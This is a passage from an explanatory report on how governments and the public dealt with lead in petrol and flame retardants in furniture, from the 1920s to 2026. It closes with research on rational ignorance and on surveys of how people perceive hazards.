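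Sales provide a third measure. The government taxed unleaded petrol at a lower rate from 1987, but Autocar's *Throwback Thursday 1989* quotes an industry leader who was disappointed that it had reached only about 2% of sales in November 1988. Many cars still needed adjustment before they could use it, and drivers did not expect to save money overall. Nine people in ten wanted lead removed, yet almost all the petrol they bought was leaded. One driver's switch makes no measurable difference to the air outside a school, so people could want a rule for everybody without changing their own fuel. This is a problem for the view that informed consumers can deal with hazards on their own. It is also a reason to take the poll seriously as evidence that people consented to a law, despite its weakness as evidence that they understood the risk.

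### Half an hour in April 1983

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing panel of independent experts chaired by the zoologist Richard Southwood, published its report on lead on 18 April 1983. It did not accept that low levels of lead had been shown to damage children's behaviour or intelligence, and based its recommendation instead on the small margin of safety. Signs of lead poisoning could occasionally appear at about 50 µg/dl in blood, and the average Briton already had about a quarter of that. The commissioners knew of no other toxin so widespread in people at even a tenth of the level that made them ill.

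They estimated that unleaded petrol would cost the average motorist perhaps £10 more a year on the most pessimistic assumptions, and that improvements in car design would probably hide even that. They rejected exhaust filters, which some MPs favoured, because somebody would have to dispose of millions of filters full of lead. They concluded that all new cars should run on unleaded petrol by 1990 at the latest, and that Britain should ask its European partners to abolish the lower limit of 0.15 grams of lead per litre.

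Within half an hour of publication, Tom King, the environment secretary, told the Commons that the government accepted the recommendations on petrol. The Labour spokesman called it a U-turn. But King still did not share the campaign's view of the science. When a Labour MP said that lead in petrol was seriously affecting children's IQs, King said it was "absolute rubbish" to claim there was conclusive evidence of this (Hansard, 1983).

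Haigh is confident that ministers moved so quickly because of the campaign and because a general election was close. Thatcher called one for 9 June, and Labour had already promised to remove lead from petrol. Southwood denied that the campaign had made the Commission study lead. The dates partly support him, because the commissioners began their review in September 1981, before CLEAR was well known. But they had planned to cover lead as one of several topics, and decided to publish on it separately because no other subject in the review caused nearly as much "public anxiety and debate". Public concern brought the report forward and made it hard for ministers to ignore. Experts decided what it would recommend.

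Ministers were also able to agree because the change had become cheaper. King told MPs that attitudes had changed markedly in two years, because the move no longer seemed to need as much investment in extra refining capacity. Many carmakers were already building models for the American market that ran on unleaded petrol, and German manufacturers had just asked their own government to go lead-free. The campaign might have failed against the united opposition of the 1970s.

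European governments agreed in 1985 that unleaded petrol must be on sale in every member state by October 1989. Haigh thinks they would not have agreed so soon without both British concern about children and German concern about forests. Britain then moved slowly, and leaded petrol stayed on sale there until 2000, 17 years after King's statement.

CLEAR's supporters knew that lead came from car exhausts and believed that it was damaging children, which is close to public comprehension. They got a faster decision than ministers had intended. This gives some support to the comprehension-first view, since the British policy that experts and officials made largely by themselves was the slowest of the three. But it does not show that the government needed to wait for the public, because Germany had not waited.

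### The last countries and small aircraft

In 1981 New Zealand's Toxic Substances Board, which advised the government, recommended removing lead from petrol on health grounds, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008). Other officials wanted a national survey of blood lead first, and the company that supplied the additive agreed. In 1982 an opposition MP proposed a law, and members of the governing party ridiculed it. One praised the purity of the country's air and "the clarity of its light". A newly elected Labour government promised unleaded petrol in 1984. Sales of leaded petrol ended in 1996, eight years after local researchers had linked lead in children's teeth to poorer results at school.

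Poorer countries generally took longer, and the industry encouraged some of them to delay. British courts convicted former executives of Associated Octel, the main supplier of the additive, of bribing officials abroad to keep buying it. In 2002 the United Nations Environment Programme helped to set up a partnership of governments, companies and campaigners to end the use of leaded petrol by 2008. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars, almost a century after GM sold the first gallon. In many of these countries nobody measured blood lead before and after the phase-out, so the benefit there is likely but undocumented.

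Small planes with piston engines still use fuel containing TEL because many of those engines need a very high resistance to knock, and engine failure is far more dangerous in the air than on the road. In October 2023 the EPA formally concluded that lead from these aircraft contributes to air pollution that may endanger public health, using much the same legal test that the court had considered in 1976. Regulators have approved some unleaded alternatives, but none that every aircraft can use without difficulty. In 2024 Congress required airports already selling leaded fuel to keep it available until the end of 2030, or until they can offer an approved unleaded fuel that suits nearly all piston-engine aircraft.

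## Flame retardants in furniture, 1972 to 2026: a hazard created by a safety rule

Companies put lead in petrol because it was a cheap way to sell better engines and fuel, but flame retardants went into sofas mainly because officials in California, and later in Britain, wanted to stop people dying in house fires. The danger was real, and the officials knew a great deal about fire. But their rules did not mention the chemicals that manufacturers would use to comply, and few people had studied how those chemicals affected people who lived with them.

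### Tris in children's nightclothes

Loose cotton nightclothes burn quickly, and many American children suffered severe burns in them. From 1972 a federal standard required young children's sleepwear to stop burning by itself soon after touching a small flame, and a second standard extended this to older children. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which was in charge, also made shops keep complying nightclothes at least 36 inches from the rest and mark both with signs in letters an inch high. The signs showed parents which pyjamas resisted flames but did not have to show how. Many polyester garments resisted flames because they contained tris(2,3-dibromopropyl) phosphate, or Tris, which made up 5 to 10% of the garment's weight.

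The chemist Arlene Blum tested Tris with Bruce Ames of the University of California, Berkeley, who had devised a quick way to screen for chemicals that damage DNA. The test uses bacteria with a faulty gene that stops them making a nutrient, grown on a plate that has almost none of it. Only bacteria whose DNA changes in a way that repairs the fault can grow into colonies. If adding a chemical produces many more colonies, the chemical is causing mutations, and chemicals that do this often cause cancer. In January 1977, Blum and Ames published *Flame-Retardant Additives as Possible Cancer Hazards* in *Science*, reporting that Tris was a mutagen and arguing that manufacturers should not use it.

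The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked for a ban, and the CPSC received a rush of inquiries. The CPSC advised people to wash new garments several times before a child wore them. On 7 April, after a two-year feeding study in animals, it banned children's clothing containing Tris. The ban also covered uncut fabric and garments bought but not yet washed (CPSC, 1977). Washing did not prevent exposure. *Children absorb tris-BP flame retardant from sleepwear* (Blum, Gold and colleagues, 1978) reported a breakdown product of Tris in the urine of ten children who were wearing or had worn treated nightclothes, and eight of them were wearing well-washed ones.

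In August 1977 an appeals court allowed the CPSC to enforce the ban only against one company at a time. Later that month the CPSC found department stores in Ohio, Massachusetts, Kentucky and Georgia still selling the garments. Manufacturers had a grievance because they had used Tris to meet one federal rule and now could not sell the stock under another. In the early 1980s the Senate asked the CPSC to comment on a bill to compensate them.

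Tris caused cancer in animals, and children absorbed it, but some people remember the episode as an overreaction. In a documentary by Retro Report, a journalism organisation, Frank Daniher recalls a "chemo-phobia" in those years, and the Los Angeles Times' *Time to fix a cure* (2007) describes parents who "panicked". Scientific discovery, public understanding and government action all came within about three months, closer together than for any other hazard in these three histories. It helped that the warning concerned one chemical in one kind of garment, which parents could stop buying.

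The alarm was limited to nightclothes. Some manufacturers had switched to a close relative, chlorinated Tris, but in 1978 Blum and others reported that it was also a mutagen. According to Scientific American's *Chemical Flame Retardants Lace Baby Products, New Study Finds*, the CPSC asked shops to label sleepwear that contained it, and manufacturers phased it out of those garments. Foam makers could still use it in furniture.

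### Twelve seconds over a small flame

California's furniture standard, TB 117, took effect in 1975. To test foam, a technician held a small flame against a strip of it for 12 seconds, took the flame away and measured how much had burned. The foam had to lose very little and stop burning. *Novel and High Volume Use Flame Retardants in US Couches* (Stapleton, Sharma and colleagues, 2012) explains that the flame represented candles, matches and lighters. The technician tested the foam without the fabric that would cover it in a chair.

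Untreated polyurethane foam is airy and catches fire easily, so it usually failed the test. Furniture makers could have protected it with a fire-resistant layer under the cover, but that would not have helped the bare foam pass. The easy solution was to mix a liquid flame retardant into the ingredients before the foam set. When the foam gets hot, bromine or chlorine from the additive enters the flame and interrupts the chemical reactions that keep it burning. PentaBDE, a mixture of polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs), worked well and blended easily. *Hand-Me-Down Hazard* (2015), a review of flame retardants in discarded foam, estimates that the United States and Canada used about 46,000 tonnes of pentaBDE between 1970 and 2004, mainly in furniture.

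Most of those sofas were sold outside California. *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?* explains that many manufacturers made everything to the state's standard because its market was so large that a separate product line for other states was not worth the trouble. A family in Ohio had no vote on the rule and had probably never heard of it. Even Californians who had wanted safer furniture had no obvious reason to ask what made it safer.

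### Britain's fires and the 1988 regulations

British officials acted later and required more. In May 1979 ten people died when stacked furniture filled with polyurethane foam caught fire at the Woolworths department store in Manchester. Firefighters knew from house fires how such furniture burned. *New Thinking on Flame Retardants* (Betts, 2008) quotes Richard Gann, a fire scientist at a US government laboratory, who warned that one burning chair "can essentially take your whole house down". It explains that once flames get through the fabric and into the foam, the fire can grow so fast that nearly everything in the room ignites at once, which is called flashover.

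Regulations in 1980 required British furniture to resist a smouldering cigarette, but furniture that did not resist a match could still be sold with a warning. Deaths in furniture fires kept rising, and according to the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the British regulator, this led ministers to make much stricter rules in 1988. Covers had to withstand a match-like flame, and foam had to pass a test in which a small stack of wooden sticks burned on top of it.

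Ordinary people in 1988 understood the hazard that the government was regulating. They had seen the fires on television news and could easily understand that foam burns. They had much less chance of understanding the flame retardants used to reduce the fire risk. This is a problem for the comprehension-first view, because people who understand one hazard well can support a rule that exposes them to another.

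### From foam to dust to people

*Monitoring Indoor Exposure to Organophosphate Flame Retardants* describes how these additives escape over time because manufacturers mix them into the foam without bonding them to it. The chemicals slowly evaporate and settle on house dust, people get the dust on their hands, and some of it reaches their mouths. Earlier studies by Stapleton, an environmental chemist at Duke University, and others found that the amount of residue on people's hands predicted the amount in their blood well. Toddlers, who play on the floor and suck their fingers, take in the most for their size, as they did with lead dust from exhausts. PBDEs also build up in animals, so people get some from food.

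Swedish researchers found the first clear evidence that this was happening. Scientists in Stockholm had kept frozen samples of donated breast milk since 1972, so they could later test them for chemicals that nobody had been looking for at the time. In 1999 Meironyté, Norén and Bergman reported that PBDEs in the milk had risen from 0.07 nanograms per gram of fat in 1972 to 4.02 in 1997, a 57-fold increase. The amounts were tiny, but they were doubling about every five years while older pollutants such as DDT were falling. Mothers could not have noticed the rise, and scientists could measure it only because the samples had been kept.

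Americans had up to ten times as much of the chemicals in their bodies as Europeans, according to *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives*. House dust in California had seven to ten times as much of the pentaBDE chemicals as dust elsewhere in the United States and Canada, according to *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children*. These differences are strong circumstantial evidence that TB 117 was responsible for the higher exposure, but they don't prove that the chemicals did harm. For evidence of harm, researchers at the time relied mostly on animal studies, in which PBDEs disturbed thyroid hormones and brain development. Later studies of people have linked PBDEs to lower IQ, though such studies have to separate the effects of the chemicals from those of everything else that differs between households, as Needleman's critics said of lead.

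Governments acted fairly quickly on this evidence. By 2004 California and the European Union had both passed bans on pentaBDE, and the EPA had reached a voluntary agreement with Chemtura, the only American manufacturer, to end production by 1 January 2005. Scientists, legislators and one company had brought this about within about six years of the Swedish paper, without public alarm on the scale of 1977. This supports the expert-first view. In 2009 the countries in the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, agreed to ban pentaBDE worldwide, though the United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. But California left TB 117 in place, so foam makers still needed a flame retardant.

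### What 102 sofas contained

Nobody outside the industry knew which flame retardants manufacturers had chosen. Stapleton's team first tested foam from 101 baby products, such as nursing pillows, pushchairs and high chairs. TB 117 also covered these products. In 2011 the team reported flame retardants in 80% of them. The most common, found in nursing pillows among other products, was chlorinated Tris, which manufacturers had taken out of children's nightclothes in the 1970s.

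For their next study, the researchers asked volunteers across the United States to cut a small cube of foam from a sofa they had bought new, wrap it in foil and post it to the laboratory with a questionnaire. The analysts did not know where or when each sofa was bought. The table shows the results for the 102 samples.

| Flame retardant in the foam | 41 sofas bought 1985–2004 | 61 sofas bought 2005–2010 |
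|---|---|---|
| PentaBDE | 16 (39%) | 1 (2%) |
| Chlorinated Tris | 10 (24%) | 32 (52%) |
| Firemaster 550, a newer mixture | 2 (5%) | 11 (18%) |
| Other chemicals, or two of these together | 2 (5%) | 13 (21%) |
| None, or only a trace | 11 (27%) | 4 (7%) |

After its withdrawal, pentaBDE almost disappeared from new sofas. But the share of sofas containing some flame retardant rose from 73% to 93%, and chlorinated Tris became the usual choice. It averaged more than 4% of the foam's weight, or over 400 grams in a sofa with ten kilograms of foam. Before 2005, sofas from California were more likely to contain a retardant than sofas from other states, although the difference could have been chance. After 2005 there was no significant difference, which suggests that the Californian standard had become the national one in practice.

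The samples came from volunteers who had heard about the study through email lists, lectures and meetings. Their sofas may not have been typical, so the percentages are not exact figures for the whole country. Blum, a co-author, was a leading campaigner against these chemicals. Neither point casts much doubt on the basic finding, because the laboratory work was blind and found the chemicals in large amounts.

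### What a buyer could know

Among sofas labelled as meeting TB 117, 98% contained a flame retardant. A well-informed buyer might have guessed this, but avoiding the label gave little protection, since about 60% of sofas without one were also treated. The label named no chemical, and most people would have found it reassuring because it certified that the product had passed a safety test.

Specialists also had trouble finding out which flame retardants furniture contained. Manufacturers treated some of their mixtures as trade secrets, and before 2012 the belief that most furniture had contained pentaBDE was based on anecdote. Stapleton's team needed a mass spectrometer to identify the chemicals, and in two sofas they found a mixture that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported in a product before. Furniture companies often bought foam ready-made, and as late as 2023 some respondents to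 a British government consultation complained that it was hard to get information about flame retardants from suppliers.

In 2006 CPSC staff estimated that people would absorb chlorinated Tris from treated furniture at twice the acceptable daily dose for adults and five times the acceptable daily dose for children. They put an adult's extra lifetime risk of cancer at 300 in a million, when the agency considers a risk above one in a million worth regulating. These figures came from an exposure model rather than measurements, and such models generally err on the side of caution. The agency did not set a limit. Officials had failed for eight months to pass on what they knew about thalidomide, whereas the Tris estimate was public, but in a technical document that hardly any sofa buyer would have read.

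The estimate deserved more attention. If 100 million people were exposed for life at that level, the model would predict roughly 30,000 additional cancers, or about 400 a year over 75 years. Fires involving upholstered furniture account for a quarter of home fire deaths in the United States, according to *Factors for Consideration in an Open-Flame Test for Assessing Fire Blocking Performance*. With about 2,500 home fire deaths a year, that is roughly 600. Flame retardants would have had to prevent a large share of these deaths to be clearly worth the risk, and nobody had shown that they did.

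In Scientific American's *Flame Retardants on the Rise in Furniture*, the industry responded that the sofa study contained no data showing that the chemicals caused health problems at the levels found. That was true, because the researchers had analysed foam, not people's health. This response also put the burden of proof back on the critics, where Robert Kehoe had wanted it for leaded petrol in 1925.

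California did have a general law, Proposition 65, that required warnings about carcinogens. The state added chlorinated Tris to its list of carcinogens in 2011, and products containing it then had to carry a warning about a chemical known to cause cancer. The standard wording did not name the chemical or indicate the size of the risk, and Californians see similar warnings in car parks and coffee shops, so even someone who read it would have learned little.

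### The campaign and the *Chicago Tribune*

Since 2007, Californian legislator Mark Leno had repeatedly tried and failed to pass bills to reduce the use of flame retardants in furniture. Some of the most effective opposition came from Citizens for Fire Safety, which presented itself as a coalition of fire professionals, doctors and community groups.

In May 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* series *Playing with Fire* showed that the group had only three members: Albemarle, ICL Industrial Products and Chemtura, the largest makers of flame retardants. The group's star witness was David Heimbach, a well-known burn surgeon from Seattle, whom it had paid. He had told Californian legislators about a baby who died of burns after a candle set fire to a pillow that had no flame retardant. The reporters could find no record of such a baby. Heimbach said in his defence that he had not been under oath.

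The reporters also found that the tobacco industry had encouraged the use of flame retardants. Cigarettes started many of the fatal fires, and for years legislators had pressed companies to make cigarettes that went out by themselves. Tobacco companies preferred to talk about flammable furniture, and they built relationships with fire officials who would do the same.

The legislators were trying to weigh the danger of fire against the danger of flame retardants, and Heimbach's story gave them false evidence about fire. Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson had faced a similar problem in 1925, when Emery Hayhurst attacked their position without revealing who paid him. In both cases, outsiders could not tell which experts were independent.

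The sociologists Alissa Cordner and Phil Brown describe the campaign against flame retardants as a multisector alliance. Scientists, environmental and health groups, and sympathetic officials worked together, and researchers such as Blum and Stapleton supplied campaigners with evidence. Firefighters were especially persuasive allies because legislators could not dismiss them as indifferent to fire as easily as they could an environmental group. Firefighters had once been natural supporters of flame retardants, but many had come to worry that smoke from treated furniture was giving them cancer, and their unions began to argue for removing the chemicals.

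The *Tribune* series brought this work to a much wider public. In June 2012, about a month after it appeared, Governor Jerry Brown told state officials to revise TB 117. The timing suggests that the publicity was decisive, although Stapleton's baby products study and years of campaigning had already built support for a change. This sequence is the best evidence in the flame retardant case for the comprehension-first view, because experts had known for years that the standard had serious side effects and the government had left it alone.

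### A cigarette instead of a flame

The new standard, TB 117-2013, took effect in January 2014. Technicians now put a lit cigarette on a small mock-up of the seat, with the cover fabric over the filling, and check whether the mock-up keeps smouldering. Many ordinary fabrics pass without chemical treatment. The standard did not ban flame retardants, but it removed the main reason for using them. Chemtura sued to restore the open-flame test and lost.

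A separate law, SB 1019, requires manufacturers to state on a label whether furniture contains added flame retardants. This let Californians choose a sofa on that basis for the first time. Regulators' new standard had already made untreated sofas widely available, so buyers could act on the label. It would have been much less useful in 2005, when most sofas on sale were treated.

In September 2017 the CPSC voted to grant a petition from campaigners for rules on a large class of flame retardants in four kinds of product, including furniture and children's goods, as Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families' *CPSC votes to protect consumers from toxic flame retardants* reports. It then warned pregnant women and parents of young children to avoid products containing them, but buyers had to find out for themselves what was in each product. *Dramatic shift in federal policy*, from the Green Science Policy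 Institute, which Blum founded, quotes commissioner Elliot Kaye, who called it "totally irrational" to assess chemicals only after they were in homes and in children's blood. He was describing the lack of pre-market approval for most chemicals.

California banned most flame retardants from new furniture, mattress foam and children's products from 2020, and several other states passed similar laws. In December 2020 Congress adopted TB 117-2013 as the national standard through a provision in a large spending and pandemic relief bill. Probably few Americans noticed, and the original standard had also spread across the country without their knowledge.

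### Whether the chemicals saved lives

The critics were not necessarily right about every kind of flame retardant or every rule, but the evidence for TB 117 is weak. In a real fire the fabric burns first, so the foam is exposed to a much larger flame than the one in the test, and a small dose of additive makes little difference. The industry often cited a government study from the 1980s, led by the fire scientist Vytenis Babrauskas, in which flame retardants gave people 15 times as long to escape. Babrauskas told the *Tribune* that the industry had misused the study, because the products he tested contained far more flame retardant than ordinary American furniture.

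The British rules, which test furniture with larger flames and so require more of the chemicals, are harder to dismiss. A statistical study for the British government in 2009 estimated that they prevented 54 deaths a year. If that is right, they have saved well over a thousand lives. But the Department for Business and Trade's *The fire safety of domestic upholstered furniture* (2026) notes that fire deaths also fell in European countries that never adopted such tests. Only 8% of English homes had a smoke alarm when the 1988 rules came in, but 25% had one by the following year, and about 93% had a working one in 2022/23. People also smoke less, cook more safely and have fewer open fires. The department concluded that it could not separate the effect of the rules from these changes, using either British figures or comparisons with other countries.

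McKenna and colleagues (2018) burned four kinds of sofa-bed in a test room. Two met the British rules with flame retardants, one met them with natural materials and a special weave, and one was an untreated model for the continental market. The two with flame retardants burned somewhat more slowly than the continental one but gave off much more carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide, the gases that kill most victims of house fires. The researchers judged these two the most dangerous. The sofa-bed made from natural materials burned very slowly and produced little toxic gas.

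Suppose, as an invented example, that careless smokers set light to 100 untreated sofas a year and that one fire in ten kills somebody, causing ten deaths. If flame retardants halve the number of fires but the smoke doubles the chance that a fire kills, there are 50 fires and still ten deaths. A smaller increase in that chance would mean fewer deaths than with untreated sofas, and a larger one would mean more. McKenna's team used a stack of burning wood, much more powerful than a match, to make sure that every sofa caught fire. Their experiment is therefore good evidence of how deadly the smoke is, but no evidence of how many fires the chemicals prevent, and preventing fires is the purpose of the British regulations.

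The natural-fibre sofa shows that a manufacturer could have met even the strict British test without the chemicals, but at a higher price or with fewer choices of cover. Officials specified a result and let companies find the cheapest way to achieve it. That is normally a sensible way to regulate, but here the cheapest way caused harm that did not appear in anybody's accounts.

### Britain's reform up to December 2026

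British governments consulted on changing the 1988 rules in 2014, 2016, 2023 and 2026. The 2014 consultation included technical evidence that the match test was flawed, because materials that passed separately could behave differently together in a finished sofa. The test remained, as furniture makers, chemical companies, fire services and environmental groups disagreed and ministers could not produce figures to settle the dispute.

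The first change applied to baby and children's products. *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure and fire risk in domestic furniture* (Whaley, Wattam and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team including officials from the regulator had worked on weighing fire risk against chemical exposure for particular products. In the UK Government's *The fire safety of domestic upholstered furniture* (2025), ministers accepted that in certain baby and children's products the chemicals posed a greater risk than fire. Those products have been exempt from the regulations since 30 October 2025 (Lewis Silkin, *New fire safety rules in force from October 2025*, 2025). The government also dropped the display label on new furniture, which it thought had little value. It said it would improve the information buyers receive about flame retardants, but it has not yet required a label like California's.

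In March 2026 the Department for Business and Trade proposed a much larger change. It would end all open-flame tests and require furniture to pass only a smoulder test, much as the United States does. The department conceded that there was so far limited evidence of actual harm to people from the chemicals still in use, and that it could not say how many lives the rules had saved. It put the burden of proof on keeping the rules and decided that the case was not good enough. Someone more worried about fire could put the burden on removing them and reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. In January 2025 the government itself had written that the rules "contributed significantly" to protecting consumers.

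The same 2025 paper promised that the highly flammable foam common before 1988, which it called a potentially catastrophic hazard, would not come back into use. Under the 2026 proposal, a manufacturer who tests the cover and filling together would not have to test the foam separately. The department thinks a smoulder test on the foam would add nothing, and promises to monitor fires and tighten the rules if the evidence requires it. That is a reasonable safeguard, but furniture lasts for many years, so a rise in deaths might take a long time to show.

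Kate Dearden, the minister responsible, wrote about the plan to the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee, which had recommended reform in 2019. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State* (2026) summarises her letter. The consultation closed on 23 June. The department promised a full response and a timetable by the end of the year, but had not published the response by early December, when the 1988 tests still applied to new sofas.

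### Whether exposure has fallen

Biomonitoring California, the state programme that measures chemicals in residents' bodies, responded to the British consultation. Its submission, *The Fire Safety of Domestic Upholstered Furniture* (2026), described California's change of standard as a public health success, although the programme ticked "neither agree nor disagree" with Britain's proposal on the form. Its researchers had followed households that replaced old furniture, or the foam inside it, with products free of flame retardants. Over a year, PBDEs in these people's blood fell between 1.9 and 3.9 times as fast as in people who changed nothing. PBDEs in their household dust fell by about half.

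This is good evidence that old sofas are an important source and that getting rid of them reduces exposure. It is weaker evidence for TB 117-2013 itself, because PBDEs had already been out of new furniture for about eight years when the standard changed, and PBDE levels were falling slowly in everyone. The chemicals that the new standard removed from sofas were mostly PBDE replacements, including chlorinated Tris. Their levels in dust fell by up to 71%, but their levels in urine did not fall significantly, probably because people are also exposed to them in cars and electronics.

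Exposure to those replacements had been rising for years. *Flame Retardant Roulette*, by the American campaign group EWG, reports a Duke-led study that found a dramatic increase in Americans' exposure to chlorinated Tris over about a decade. The Chicago Tribune (2014) covered a study in which all 48 mothers and children tested had a breakdown product of chlorinated Tris in their urine. In Europe, *Exposure to flame retardants in European children* reports on blood and urine samples taken from 2,136 children in nine countries between 2014 and 2021. Two of the PBDEs were found in fewer than 40% of the samples, but 99% contained a breakdown product of the newer phosphate-based retardants.

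Old furniture will keep releasing pentaBDE for some time. *Hand-Me-Down Hazard* describes a sofa more than two decades old whose foam was still about 4% pentaBDE by weight. At least in California, people who can afford a new sofa have been able to avoid flame retardants since 2014. Those who buy second-hand or keep the sofa they have often cannot, and no old sofa has a label naming the chemicals in its foam.

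## What research found about public judgement of hazards

Most people who bought leaded petrol, thalidomide or a treated sofa did not know what harm it might do until someone raised the issue publicly. One explanation is that finding out was not worth the effort.

### Why it can be sensible not to know

The American economist Anthony Downs (1957) pointed out in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* that even free information takes time to absorb, so a sensible person stops looking for it when the benefit no longer justifies the time. Voters gain almost nothing from looking further, because one vote hardly ever decides an election, however much is at stake. Downs concluded that political ignorance was a reasonable response to living in a large democracy rather than apathy. Economists now call this rational ignorance.

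A hypothetical example compares the value of removing a hazard with the value of the time needed to understand it. The CPSC estimated that chlorinated Tris in furniture gave adults an extra lifetime cancer risk of 300 in a million. Suppose that all these cancers are fatal and that preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly what American agencies assume. A rule that got rid of the chemical would then be worth $3,000 to each adult. Suppose also that learning about the cancer evidence, the exposure estimates and the fire statistics takes 20 hours, and that an hour is worth $15. That time is worth $300, so learning about the chemical appears well worthwhile.

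But the voter gets the $3,000 only if his vote changes the rule. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Even if the winner were certain to change the rule, the expected return on 20 hours of study would be $3,000 divided by 60 million, or 0.005 cents, enough to pay for about a hundredth of a second of reading.

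For the public as a whole, though, studying the subject is worth the cost. If 100 million adults are exposed, the rule is worth $300 billion to them, and studying the subject would cost them $30 billion. They would all be better off if everyone studied it, but each person does better by leaving it to the others. A hundred specialists could spend a year on the question for 200,000 hours of work, instead of the two billion hours the public would spend. This is the economic case for the expert-first view, as long as the public has some reason to trust the specialists.

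This calculation counts only the voter's own gain. For someone who cares as much about the other people exposed, a one in 60 million chance of winning $300 billion is worth $5,000, which easily justifies 20 hours. Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan used an argument like this to explain why people vote at all. The argument is fragile because presidential elections involve many issues. If the result has only a 1% chance of settling this rule, the $5,000 becomes $50.

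Unlike a voter, a shopper who learns how to avoid a chemical gets the whole benefit without persuading anybody. Rational ignorance therefore explains least about hazards that people can avoid on their own. In 2006 sofa buyers could hardly avoid flame retardants, since most sofas contained them, with or without a label.

Downs thought four kinds of people would inform themselves anyway: those who enjoy politics, expect a very close election, want to sway other voters or want to lobby. The exception for close elections looks weak. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, an essay published by a libertarian website, reports widespread voter ignorance during the American election of 2000, one of the closest ever. Everyone else relies on what Downs called "free" information, such as conversation with friends or a newspaper in a barber's shop. This is why news coverage mattered so much in 1924 and 1962, and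 why people knew so little in the decades when newspapers had no story to print.

People who earn their living from a product have much better reasons to study it than people who buy it. Most families earn money from one or two sources but spend it on thousands of things, so a flammability rule mattered a great deal to three chemical companies and very little to any one household. Downs concluded that governments would tend to favour producers over consumers, even though consumers have more votes, and that lobbyists would give the uninformed a biased selection of facts. Citizens for Fire Safety, the industry group in California, fits that description, but one of its witnesses went further and told a false story. However, Downs offered reasoning rather than data, and consumers do sometimes win.

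### Deaths per hour and feelings of dread

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour how they judged hazards. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying, hunting and using electricity, and put a dollar value on the benefits. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept risks about a thousand times greater in activities they chose, such as skiing, than in ones imposed on them. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit went with eight times the risk.

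Starr assumed that society had found a reasonable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so people could count as accepting a risk they had never heard of. On that assumption, Americans in 1960 had weighed up the risk of lead in petrol and accepted it, although one laboratory had told them there was no risk.

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online with 75 Americans and the same 30 items in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

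One group ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that an item twice as risky got 20. Another group did the same for benefits. Both groups then said whether each risk was acceptable or how many times safer it ought to be. Finally, they rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales, including how voluntary the risk was, how soon death would follow, how well scientists and the people exposed understood it, and whether people could think about it calmly or had a gut dread of it.

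The researchers averaged each item's ratings on the nine scales and looked for scales that rose and fell together. When people thought that those exposed to a risk understood it poorly, they usually also thought it was new and slow to cause harm. They usually thought that the items they dreaded could kill many people at once and were beyond anyone's control. Factor analysis, a statistical method, combines such overlapping scales into a few broader ones. Two broader scales, which researchers call dread and unknown risk, accounted for 84% of the variation in the average ratings in the newer study and 80% in the 1978 study.

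People ranked hazards by perceived risk in much the same order in 2013, when Fox-Glassman and Weber collected their answers, as in 1978. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Item | Death is delayed (7 = most) | Unknown to people exposed (7 = most) | Unknown to science (7 = most) | Dread (7 = most) | Perceived risk |
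|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 77 |
| Nuclear power | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 64 |
| Smoking | 5.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 56 |
| Motorcycles | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 48 |
| Pesticides | 5.2 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 31 |
| X-rays | 5.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Antibiotics | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 20 |
| Food preservatives | 5.5 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 17 |

Participants thought that scientists knew far more than ordinary people about pesticides, X-rays and additives, but no more about handguns or motorcycles. This perceived gap was widest for products that do their harm slowly and out of sight, like the three in this report. Smoking was the exception. Its harm is just as slow, but participants thought that smokers understood it precisely, evidently because decades of publicity had made it familiar.

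Dread raised the perceived risk of an item, and being unknown lowered it by about as much, which seems to contradict the common idea that people fear what they do not know. *High impact low probability events*, a review, describes hazards high on both scales as ones that people find highly threatening. The discrepancy may be partly because "unknown" covers two things. When Fox-Glassman and Weber separated the nine scales, people rated newer hazards as riskier, but they rated a hazard as less risky if those exposed knew little about it. A parent may worry about a new technology in the news but not about an old additive that nobody has mentioned. The two scales overlap heavily and the researchers had only 30 items, so they could not separate the effects with much confidence.

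In 2013, perceived risk was also a poor guide to how much people wanted risks reduced. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item, yet on average their answers implied that the risk was about acceptable. They wanted cars, which they thought less dangerous, to be five to eight times safer. The average for handguns may hide strongly opposed views. In 1978, people had wanted the largest reductions in the risks they rated highest.

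Average ratings hide disagreement between people. Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, repeated the survey with 382 people and added nine newer concerns, including global warming and fake news. Dread and unknown risk appeared again in the averages, but individuals' answers supported them only modestly, so the two factors describe how hazards differ better than how any one person thinks. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) addresses this problem for AI by sorting a large national sample of American adults into groups with similar views of its risks and benefits.

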